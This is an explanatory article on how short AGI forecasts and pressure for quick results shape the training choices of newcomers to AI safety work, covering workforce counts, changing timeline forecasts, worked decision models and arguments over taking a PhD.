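# How short AGI timelines and pressure for speed affect recruitment and training for AI safety work

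## AI safety work, the route into it, and forecasts of AGI

AI safety work is technical research, policy work and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the field's planning depends on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, though authors differ on both the definition and the date. Many of those who recruit and train newcomers think AGI may be only a few years away, and many work in a culture that prizes quick results. Both pressures affect who enters the field, how long and how carefully they prepare, and who gives up along the way.

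A student finishing a computer science degree this winter might want to work on AI safety and think AGI may be three years away. She could apply now for a research placement of a few months and hope for a job by next autumn. She could also start a five-year doctorate and become a much better researcher, but she would finish two years after the date she has in mind. Neither she nor anyone advising her knows when AGI will arrive. The doctorate would leave her no time to use what she learned if she is right about the date, but the quicker route may leave her without skills she would have used for a decade if AGI comes ten years later than she thinks.

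### The work and the way in

Technical safety research includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), control (getting useful work from a model even if it has bad aims) and the security of AI systems. Policy work includes legal research, lobbying and writing the internal rules of AI companies. The field also includes operations staff, grantmakers and people who do field-building (attracting newcomers, training them, placing them in jobs or funding them). Employers include AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, independent research nonprofits, university groups, think tanks, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

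People in the field call the route into AI safety work the talent pipeline. Someone reads about AI risk or joins a student group, takes a short course, wins a place on a fellowship (a paid, mentored research placement, usually of a few months), and then looks for a lasting job. Some do a second fellowship first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, describes fellowships as the default entry for researchers. Generalists, who might run an organisation's operations or a training programme, have few such schemes, and personal connections seem to be their most promising route. In policy, some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, and many are tied to Washington or Brussels. Short timelines therefore affect branches of the field differently, since a law degree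 takes just as long however urgent the work seems.

About 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the best available count, with some 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. The figure for 2022 was about 400. That is growth of roughly 40% a year, though the later list was also more thorough. A curve fitted to technical full-time equivalents alone since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

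The count adds up estimated staff at 115 organisations known for AI safety, so it reflects who those organisations employ more than who does the work. It is probably too low overall, because it misses many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. It also lists one Berkeley centre at 10 people, though the centre put its own technical staff at about 18. Some entries are too high. A Cambridge centre listed at 25 works on many subjects, and perhaps a quarter of its staff work on the relevant risks.

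There is no comparable figure for 2026. In the spring, Zurek listed a reliable 2026 headcount among the things somebody ought to publish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests hundreds of people but covers only part of the field. Applying the two growth rates to the figure of 1,100 gives roughly 1,300 to 1,550 for autumn 2026, but this is only an extrapolation.

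The number of people in training is easier to estimate. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and governance programmes to add a number in the mid-hundreds. One year's fellows would be about twice the whole workforce counted in 2025. The headcount may be far too low, many fellows may move from one temporary position to another, and many may leave. All three are probably true to some degree, but the headcount doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

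### What a timeline is

In this field, a person's "timelines" are the probabilities they assign to AGI arriving by different dates. People often quote a single year, usually the median, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That year alone doesn't show how likely they think AGI is to arrive much earlier or later, which matters most to someone choosing how long to train.

AGI timelines are usually, if loosely, called short when a large share of the probability falls within about five years. A median date doesn't show how widely the probability is spread, and a wide spread gives people reasons both to train quickly and to prepare for a long career. Suppose two people both put the median six years away. The first gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years and an 80% chance within fifteen, while the second gives it 10% within three years and 90% within nine.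 A three-year training course has a 30% chance of ending too late under the first forecast, but only 10% under the second. Yet the first person also has more reason to prepare for a long career, because the first forecast leaves a 20% chance that AGI takes more than fifteen years.

Forecasters also attach their dates to different events:

- The forecasting site Metaculus asks about a system that can pass for human in a two-hour hostile interrogation, assemble a model car, and score well on set tests of knowledge and programming.
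- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its later milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

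An Automated Coder could arrive well before AGI as Hassabis defines it, so a forecast for one and a forecast for the other may be compatible even if they are a couple of years apart.

### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

AGI timelines shortened sharply at the start of 2025. OpenAI had just released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company knew how to build AGI, and that Hassabis put it three to five years away. The Metaculus forecast for AGI was July 2031.

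By the end of the year that forecast had moved out to November 2033. One cause was that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, had not made models much better at messy tasks like booking a flight. Another was the expense of running reasoning models. Wiblin reckoned that more than two-thirds of their gains came from letting them think for longer, which raises the cost of every question and which the world's supply of chips could not let developers extend many more times. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt came to think that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a sizeable breakthrough, because steady progress along known lines would not be enough.

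Expectations changed again almost immediately. From December 2025, programmers found that Anthropic's new coding agents could work on substantial projects unsupervised. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors had revised their estimate of how fast AI was improving at long programming tasks. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half months as they had earlier assumed.

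In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called the previous episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published and took back part of its argument. A newer analysis had found that AI's cost on programming tasks stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks grew longer. His timelines had shortened by about a year. He still thought AGI in the mid-2030s was possible, partly because nobody knows how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to running a business or directing research.

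Forecasts shortened further in the autumn. In October, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He had said three to five years earlier in the year, although outlets differ on the earlier figures. The AI Futures forecasts moved the most. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of the group's forecasters thought it likely to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

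The forecasters changed their forecast because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. A change of a year or more in the forecast therefore depends heavily on one very uncertain number. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the same group (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had acknowledged that its earlier method was weak because nobody can say what length of programming task would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

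Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could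 take several years.

The record is more mixed on other measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of 2025 benchmark results was close on most tests but clearly underestimated progress on one, a cybersecurity test. The boldest scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

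This scoring is a strong reason not to dismiss short timelines as hype, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date. Todd could score forecasts of test results and revenue because the actual figures are known, whereas nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI. The open question is whether AI will manage long, ill-defined work, and benchmarks measure that ability worst.

Serious forecasters defend a three-year timeline to AGI, but the student could also have ten years. Even ten is short by older standards; Wiblin points out that long-standing sceptics of AGI such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus now say about a decade. The median forecasts are also unstable. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in January 2025 has seen the consensus move later by more than two years and then move earlier again before graduating.

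### A deadline and a habit of haste

When a newcomer skips a degree or rushes out a first paper, observers tend to attribute it to short timelines. The newcomer may expect AGI by, say, 2029 and be planning backwards from that date. A working culture that rewards fast, visible output, whatever anyone believes about AGI, could also lead to the same choices.

Pressure to work long hours and produce results quickly can arise without short AGI timelines. In a 2019 Nature survey of 6,320 PhD students around the world, 49% reported a culture of long hours at their university, sometimes including work through the night, and few of them can have been working fast because of AGI. AI safety fellowships would create similar pressure even if everybody expected AGI in 2060, because they last only a few months and fellows need something to show for their next application, which is due before the fellowship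 ends.

People can also believe in a deadline without rushing. The head of a training programme who expects AGI in 2029 might still insist on a year of careful apprenticeship, because poor research won't help anyone in 2029 either. Often, though, belief and haste occur together. Lifland and colleagues gave their belief as the reason for speed when they wrote that they wanted to publish their November forecast quickly "given the urgency of the topic". They warned that the forecast might contain modelling errors.

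The remedy for haste depends on whether it comes from belief in short timelines or from the culture. If belief drives it, better forecasts, or better reasoning from them, should change what people do. If the culture drives it, fellows would keep rushing even if forecasts lengthened by five years, because funders and mentors would still judge them on what they had finished by the end of the term. The period in late 2025 when forecasts lengthened might in principle have tested this, since training plans should have lengthened too if belief were the main cause. But it lasted only a few months, less time than most programmes need to redesign anything.

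### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the student's choice. Decision models calculate how long to train, given numbers that have to come from elsewhere. Written arguments for and against long degrees cover considerations that the models leave out, but usually don't measure them. Organisations' records show whom a programme admitted and where those people went, but seldom what they would have done otherwise. Surveys and interviews record what employers and candidates report. First-hand accounts describe how haste feels, though only for people who chose to write about it. Research on time pressure in other occupations includes experiments, but the people studied were doing rather different work.

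The literature on the field itself is thin, and Zurek warns that the review relies heavily on a handful of organisations that publish a great deal, above all MATS, a large fellowship programme for safety researchers. The review draws on surveys, interviews, job listings and counts of alumni. It describes no experiment that assigned people at random to longer or shorter training, or to different beliefs about AGI. Without such an experiment, comparisons can mislead, because people who take the three-month route differ from those who take the doctorate in age, savings, prior skill and, very likely, in when they expect AGI. Any of these could account for a difference in how their careers turn out.

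## Models of how long to train before an uncertain deadline

Training makes a person more capable in every later year, but it delays the start of their work. A two-year course is a small part of a forty-year career. But if AI safety work stops mattering once AGI arrives, and AGI could arrive in three years, the same course might use up most of the time in which the person could contribute.

With a known deadline, it is easy to calculate whether training is worthwhile. Suppose a year of training makes a researcher 50% more productive, and three years remain. She can work for all three at her present rate, or train for one and work for two at the higher rate. Either way, she does three years' worth of work at her present rate. Training first lets her get more done if the deadline is more than three years away, and less if it is sooner.

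Models of how long to train weight each possible date for AGI by its probability. A quick version uses only the probability that AGI will arrive after the training ends. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, applied this to a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 41% chance of arriving more than six years later and a 9% chance of having arrived already. Excluding the 9%, a career that started six years late would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would be worth it if it made the person a little over twice as effective. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), made a similar calculation for writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

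Most of the gap between 45% and 80% comes from differences in the forecasts. Lawsen used a forecast with a median of July 2027, which he warned against taking at face value, while Ord's median is 2038.

This shortcut suits a book better than a career. A book can have much of its effect soon after publication, but a researcher who graduates a year before AGI works for only one year, and the shortcut gives that year the same value as a whole career. A fuller model has to include the working years left in each scenario.

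### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd, a director of the MATS fellowship programme, had noticed newcomers adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that could pay off only if AGI came soon. Many of them lacked the experience to contribute much in that case. Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023) offers them a way to check the decision. ("Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option that makes some quantity largest, and the squiggle means "roughly".) The exercise has four steps:

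1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. For each of those years, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Weight each estimate by the probability of its year, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Kidd suspected that most people without research experience would need different plans for different AGI arrival years, since a doctorate in a top laboratory makes most people much better at some aspects of research. Anyone who didn't want to bet on one date could blend the plans, or require a plan that would still achieve some minimum if AGI arrived in 2027. Kidd also warned against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan one already likes, and suggested asking what would go wrong if everybody in the field used the method.

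Some commenters objected to the inputs. One reader put most of their probability on AGI arriving within five years and asked why the exercise didn't use 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that the listed years were a default and people could choose their own. Another reader thought newcomers overestimate how long it takes to become useful. A few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. A third complained that aspiring researchers say they could have no impact if AGI came soon, without having considered faster routes such as governance or outreach.

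Other commenters objected to treating the plan as fixed. Someone could follow a short-timeline plan until 2027 and change course if AGI hadn't arrived, so a model should evaluate a sequence of plans with points at which to switch. The choice of plan also affects what a person learns. In practice, a student is uncertain about when AGI will arrive and how useful she would be if it came sooner, so she has a reason to learn more about both that she would lack if she were certain that AGI would arrive in 2042. From an internship this summer, for example, she might learn that she dislikes research before she commits five years to it.

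One commenter, who expected dangerous AGI in about fifteen years, used a rule from the mathematics of search, which is to explore for roughly the first 37% of the available time and then commit. This allowed five or six years of exploring, but the answer depended on when the commenter started counting. Including an earlier software job left about three years, and including a computer science degree as well left less than one.

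### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show what these choices depend on. Suppose the student's work stops mattering after two years with probability 0.5, after five years with probability 0.3, and after eleven years with probability 0.2. Under plan A, she starts work now and produces one unit of work a year. Under plan B, she trains for a year, producing nothing, and then produces 1.5 units a year. Under plan C, she spends five years on a doctorate, producing half a unit a year, and then produces three units a year.

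| Plan | Work stops mattering after 2 years (50%) | After 5 years (30%) | After 11 years (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: start now | 2 | 5 | 11 | 4.7 |
| B: train for one year | 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 5.55 |
| C: five-year doctorate | 1 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 5.35 |

The expected total is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For plan B that is 0.75 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.55, the highest of the three. B has a higher expected total than A because a year of training makes up for the lost work time after three years, and the student has 4.7 years on average. C does better than B only if she has more than about seven years and four months. That happens in just one scenario, but C does so much better there that its expected total is almost as high as B's.

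If she produced nothing during the doctorate, instead of half a unit a year, C would fall from 5.35 to 3.6 and come last by a wide margin. This is one reason people argue over whether a doctorate is more like a junior research job or more like school.

Taken literally, Kidd's rule picks C. The best plan for a two-year deadline is A, which scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. For five years it is B, at 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, and for eleven it is C, at 20.5 × 0.2 = 4.1. The rule counts only what each plan achieves in the scenario for which it is best. More than half of B's expected total comes from the eleven-year scenario, where B does well but is not the best plan, so the rule omits it. The rule would still pick C if the doctorate yielded nothing along the way (18 × 0.2 = 3.6), even though C would then have the lowest expected total. Kidd's advice to blend plans reduces the problem. A complete fix, which takes a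 few more minutes, is to estimate what every plan would achieve in every scenario, weight each result by the scenario's probability, and add up the results for each plan.

A cautious student might prefer another rule. If she wants the best result in the worst case, she should choose A, which guarantees two units. If she wants to minimise her largest possible regret, she should choose C, which never falls more than 3.5 units short of the best plan for the actual deadline. B can fall 5.5 short and A 9.5. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret rather than maximising impact as a planning error, but in this example it would lower her expected total by only 0.2 units. If the doctorate yielded nothing until she finished, she would minimise regret by choosing B instead, which has the highest expected total anyway.

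The ranking of B and C is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Moving five percentage points from the two-year scenario to the eleven-year one puts C ahead, about 6.3 to 6.2. No forecaster can tell a 50% chance from a 45% chance on a question like this, so the student could reasonably treat the two plans as tied and choose based on which she would enjoy or do well.

She can also reconsider as time passes. If two years go by without AGI, only the longer scenarios remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the average time left is 5.4 years, more than she had at the start. In this example, she is still better off staying on whichever path she took. If she is on plan B, she can expect 8.1 more units by continuing and 6.7 by switching to the doctorate. If she started the doctorate on the first day, she can expect 8.7 more by finishing it and 8.1 by dropping out and working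 at plan B's rate.

### Why an early year might count for more

The models so far count a unit of work the same whenever the student does it, but many people in the field doubt that timing makes no difference. One commenter on Kidd's post thought it more useful to be one researcher among 300 than one among 1,500. A commenter on Lawsen's post roughly estimated that the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger came. By that estimate, a year of labour now would be worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later.

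Suppose each year of the student's work counts 20% less than the year before, so the first year has a weight of 1, the next 0.8, the next 0.64, and so on. The expected totals become about 2.82 for A, 2.73 for B and 2.02 for C, so starting now gives the highest total.

Plan B loses its lead because discounting later years cuts the average time left from 4.7 years to 2.82, just under the three that a year of training needs to make up for the time it takes. The doctorate loses far more value because her most productive years would start in year six, when each unit of work counts for only a third of a unit done today. Her three units a year would then be worth about one.

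A and B are tied at a discount rate of about 17% a year, and A is better at higher rates. If the value of one person's work falls in proportion to the size of the field, a 17% discount corresponds to the field growing 21% a year, which is the long-run growth rate of the technical safety workforce. The whole field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate A leads by 2.39 to 2.09. The student's choice may therefore depend on whether she uses the growth rate of the technical workforce or that of the whole field.

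It also depends on whether a bigger field really makes each member less useful. Lawsen replied to the commenter that several effects push the other way:

- People who work shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like.
- Experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field grows, if most of the growth is in juniors who need direction.
- A doctorate replaces the least productive years of a career, so it doesn't simply push every year of work back.

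The commenter also argued for starting early because some work has to happen in order. Ten people working for ten years will get much further than a hundred working for one, because later steps need the results of earlier ones. This is a reason for the field to have started some lines of work long ago, but it gives a particular newcomer a reason to start early only if she can contribute to the early steps.

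### Which deadline to plan for

A person who can prepare for only one possible date might give an early date more weight than its probability alone would justify. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave two main reasons. The first, which he called nearsightedness, is that people have a better idea of what will be useful if AI arrives soon, because less will have changed by then. The second is diminishing returns. If AI arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on making it safe, so one person's contribution will add less.

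To model diminishing returns, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth a hundred times more in the smaller effort. In general, the value of an extra year is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work done before the deadline.

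Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to estimate how the two scenarios differed. Their median guesses were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI would be worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI.

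That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work on a problem leads to more work, so a 1% increase in the total now keeps it 1% larger until the deadline. This growth model uses only the 0.22 and the ratio of work already done on the two problems. The researchers estimated that three times as much work had been done on late AI, which gives a result of 0.66 and favours planning for late AI by about half. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early AI.

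His inputs were too uncertain to support much more than that. In the direct model, combining all the lowest guesses gives a ratio of about 0.12, and all the highest give about 150. Forecasts have also changed since 2015. If early AI were as likely as late AI and his colleagues' other guesses still held, even the growth model would favour the early scenario by three to one.

The difference between the two models also matters for the invented example. Discounting work by 20% a year fits the growth model, in which early work is worth more because it leads to more work later. In the direct model, the value of the student's work depends on how much everyone has done by the deadline, not on when she does it. If the field's accumulated work grows by 25% a year, each unit she produces is worth 64% of its present value with a two-year deadline, 33% with a five-year deadline and 9% with an eleven-year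 one. With those weights, A and B tie at about 1.3, and C is well behind at 0.9. The case for starting immediately therefore relies on the assumption that a beginner's first year of work will draw in or help train other people, which is a lot to expect.

Cotton-Barratt was partly answering an earlier Global Priorities Project essay by Ord. Ord had argued for spending the next decade mostly on setting a direction, improving one's own abilities and growing the field, and leaving more of the direct work until later. Twelve years later, people who accept that reasoning still have to decide whether it is time to do more of the direct work.

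#### A master's degree under four sets of assumptions

*Timelines to what?* (2026), by Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving, shows how much the decision to train first can depend on the weight given to early years. Levin imagines a two-year master's in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, five years of work at 1.4 times the ordinary rate with the degree exactly equals seven years at the ordinary rate without it. Replacing the single arrival date with a spread of dates makes the degree narrowly better.

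Levin then stops treating AGI as a cut-off, because some of the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out may come after it. Using rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, he places 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 45% in the following eight years, and 40% later. The student gives up the 15% while she studies and gains 40% of the 45%, or 18%, so the degree comes out three percentage points ahead.

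Finally, Levin counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in the following eight years, because fewer people are doing it and the companies and politicians involved are easier to identify. This makes skipping the degree a much better choice than completing it. He adapted the multiplier from answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey, and he says it may be totally wrong. But if his other numbers are right, she is better off skipping the degree at any multiplier above 1.2.

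#### Forethought's case for later dates

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, disputes the assumption behind multipliers like Levin's. It compares how much a given effort would achieve, which it calls leverage, in worlds where AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison sets aside how likely each date is.

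Forethought agrees that fewer people are preparing for 2027 and that the risk is higher then, which is the usual argument for focusing on it. But later dates allow money and skilled people to accumulate, and they leave more time to work out what would help. Forethought also argues that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. So the benefit of the work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. If a faster transition makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power instead, avoiding an AI takeover in 2027 gains less.

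Two of the researchers estimated that second factor separately. Each guessed four probabilities for each date: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't then go badly wrong in working out or combining what they want. One researcher's guesses multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, which makes the future worth 29% more with the later date. The other's multiply to 0.044 and 0.068, which makes it worth 54% more. Both also rated 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

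Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% or 54% more in that world than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks this is probably true of experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. It is probably not true of funders, who should focus on dates closer to 2035 because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. For people working to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours dates ten or more years away, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work.

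The researchers put little trust in their own figures, writing that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline ahead. They gave more weight to the general point that leverage depends on what the future is worth as well as on how much risk one can remove.

Forethought's advice to concentrate on short timelines is for people who know enough to do direct work today. A student doesn't yet, but her ability, like a funder's money, can grow if she has time to invest in it. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about AI careers, Benjamin Todd suggests asking when one's own impact will peak. He thinks this leaves time to invest in oneself on all but the most extreme short timelines. Work aimed at an early date isn't wasted if the date passes, because, as Forethought notes, it also builds a community of researchers who can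 move on to other problems.

### Waiting for better tools

AI agents can already write much of the code that a safety experiment needs, and they are improving quickly, which gives researchers a reason to put off some of their work. If the engineering time for a project halved each year, a project that needs twelve months of coding now would need three months if started two years from now. A researcher who waited would get the result fifteen months later than one who started today, but would have nine more months for other work.

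For very long projects, waiting might even bring the result forward. If better tools became available after a year and halved the time needed for a three-year coding project, a team that waited for them would finish six months before a team that started immediately. This assumes that the team that started first could never adopt the better tools. Usually it could, so most of the gain from waiting is in saved labour.

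The argument for postponing work doesn't apply to everything. Security flaws are worth finding before an attacker does, and results lose value with delay if other researchers are waiting for them or if they could affect a policy decision this year. Some projects are worth doing by hand because they teach a lasting skill. Long experiments on models that will soon be out of date are the best to postpone, since a later team could repeat them more cheaply on a system that people still use. But if everyone saves their effort for a final sprint just before AGI, they may misjudge the date and start too late.

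With better tools, the student loses less by spending this year learning, because she could do some of the engineering she misses more quickly later. If tools make each year's research 25% more productive than the last, that exactly cancels the 20% annual discount for a growing field, and plan B returns to first place with 5.55 units. But the tools would also make everyone else more productive, which would restore some of the discount, and they may take over the junior work she is training to do.

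### The inputs nobody has measured

Each of these models requires an estimate of how much training improves a person's work. The 1.5 and 3 in the example are made up, and so is Levin's 40%. No study has measured how much more an AI safety researcher achieves after a three-month fellowship, a master's or a doctorate than they would have without it.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a calculation by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a distant substitute for lack of direct data on how training affects productivity. The student took a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The calculation uses 0.3 as the productivity of a researcher in the first two years of a career, assuming that juniors mostly belong to that half. But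 the Norwegian figures cover tenured staff, so they measure differences among established academics, not how much training would raise a given person's productivity.

A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group the student had cited, later pointed out two errors in the calculation's other numbers, and the student now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk from AI, so the student assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the risk by 5%, a figure suggested in a forum comment. Depending on that assumption, the whole field might be reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. This uncertainty cancels out when the student compares plans that all have the same kind of effect, but it matters if an experienced researcher can do things that no number of beginners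 could.

A similar problem affects counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. The same calculation assumes that 30% of a new researcher's work would not otherwise get done, but its author doubts that anyone could measure the true share. If a beginner is easy to replace and a specialist isn't, plan A is worth less than the calculated 4.7 units, and longer training looks better. If employers would have hired someone equally good at either level, the ranking doesn't change.

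Only part of the discount for a growing field has been measured. There are rough counts of how many people work on AI safety, but no estimates of how much less each person contributes as that number rises. Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* and the 20% in the invented example are both assumptions, and he warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could measure some of this if it chose among borderline applicants by lottery and compared the work of those accepted and rejected a few years later. This would estimate how much a few months of training add, but the student in the invented example gives a 50% chance that the deadline will come before the results do.

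## Arguments over taking a long degree

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, so short timelines weaken the case for it more than for any other training a newcomer is likely to consider. People in AI safety have argued about it at length, mostly in forum posts and comments. They draw on their own careers and those of people they know, and hardly any have data.

### Training research leads

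*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case for the degree. It mainly presents the opinions of Adam Gleave, who took a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Gleave thinks the field is short of research leads, who come up with ideas, discard the weak ones and decide what to do when results come in. He thinks most other jobs don't need a doctorate, and that someone who wants to be very good at building and running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

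Learning to judge ideas takes many attempts. Testing one idea can take six months, so a person who learns only from finished projects tests about ten ideas in five years. An experienced supervisor can often recognise a dead end at once, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback every week. The supervisor is predicting how an idea will turn out and will sometimes be wrong, so Gleave advises students to learn how as many good researchers as possible would judge an idea, and expects them to end up disagreeing with their supervisor about some things.

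He thinks the alternatives provide less of this practice. Independent researchers usually work alone, and few experienced people can spare them an hour every other week, which Gleave considers the minimum for most learners. Engineers in companies mostly carry out other people's plans. Safety nonprofits often have a fixed agenda too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. A doctoral student typically has three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky lines of research, and a supervisor who benefits when students do well.

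Readers of Gleave's post on the forum LessWrong disputed this comparison. One wrote that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and told applicants to question a supervisor's current students. But he thought even an ordinary programme teaches habits that safety researchers without close mentoring often lack, such as comparing results with a baseline and reporting confidence intervals. Another reader, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is typical, a doctorate is a slow way to learn the skill Gleave's argument depends on.

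Commenters also disagreed about who trains researchers now. One offered to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. An OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree reported getting regular advice from a manager and colleagues, but warned that the case was unusual. Gleave had observed that most research leads in industry seem to have PhDs. That could be because doctoral training produces good research leads, or because universities admit people who would have become good ones anyway. He acknowledged that admissions might explain much of the success of the doctoral students he had known.

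New research leads may not find jobs even when research leads are in short supply. Commenting on Gleave and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one research lead complained that large funders mostly pay for a few favoured topics, while smaller grants can take more than three months to obtain and last only a year. The research lead was tempted to leave the field for a while. Gleave called this an important point and said that funders and employers often have narrow interests. A student could therefore spend five years learning to set her own research direction and then fail to get funding for it.

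### How much the forecast matters

Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead. He calls this unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better on a ten-year timeline, which leaves five years to use the skill. A LessWrong commenter objected that AI expected "within ten years" could arrive next year. Another replied that a doctorate might still be worthwhile if it tripled the quality of someone's research but halved the time left to do it.

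If AGI arrives in exactly ten years, a student who starts work now will do ten years' worth of research. If she first spends five years on a doctorate and then works at three times the rate, she will do fifteen. But if AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, she can expect to do five years' worth by starting now. With the doctorate, she has a 50% chance of graduating in time, and her expected output after the degree, allowing for the chance that she doesn't finish, is 3.75 years' worth. The doctorate would be at least as productive only if her research during the degree were worth at least a third of what she would have done in a job over the same period.

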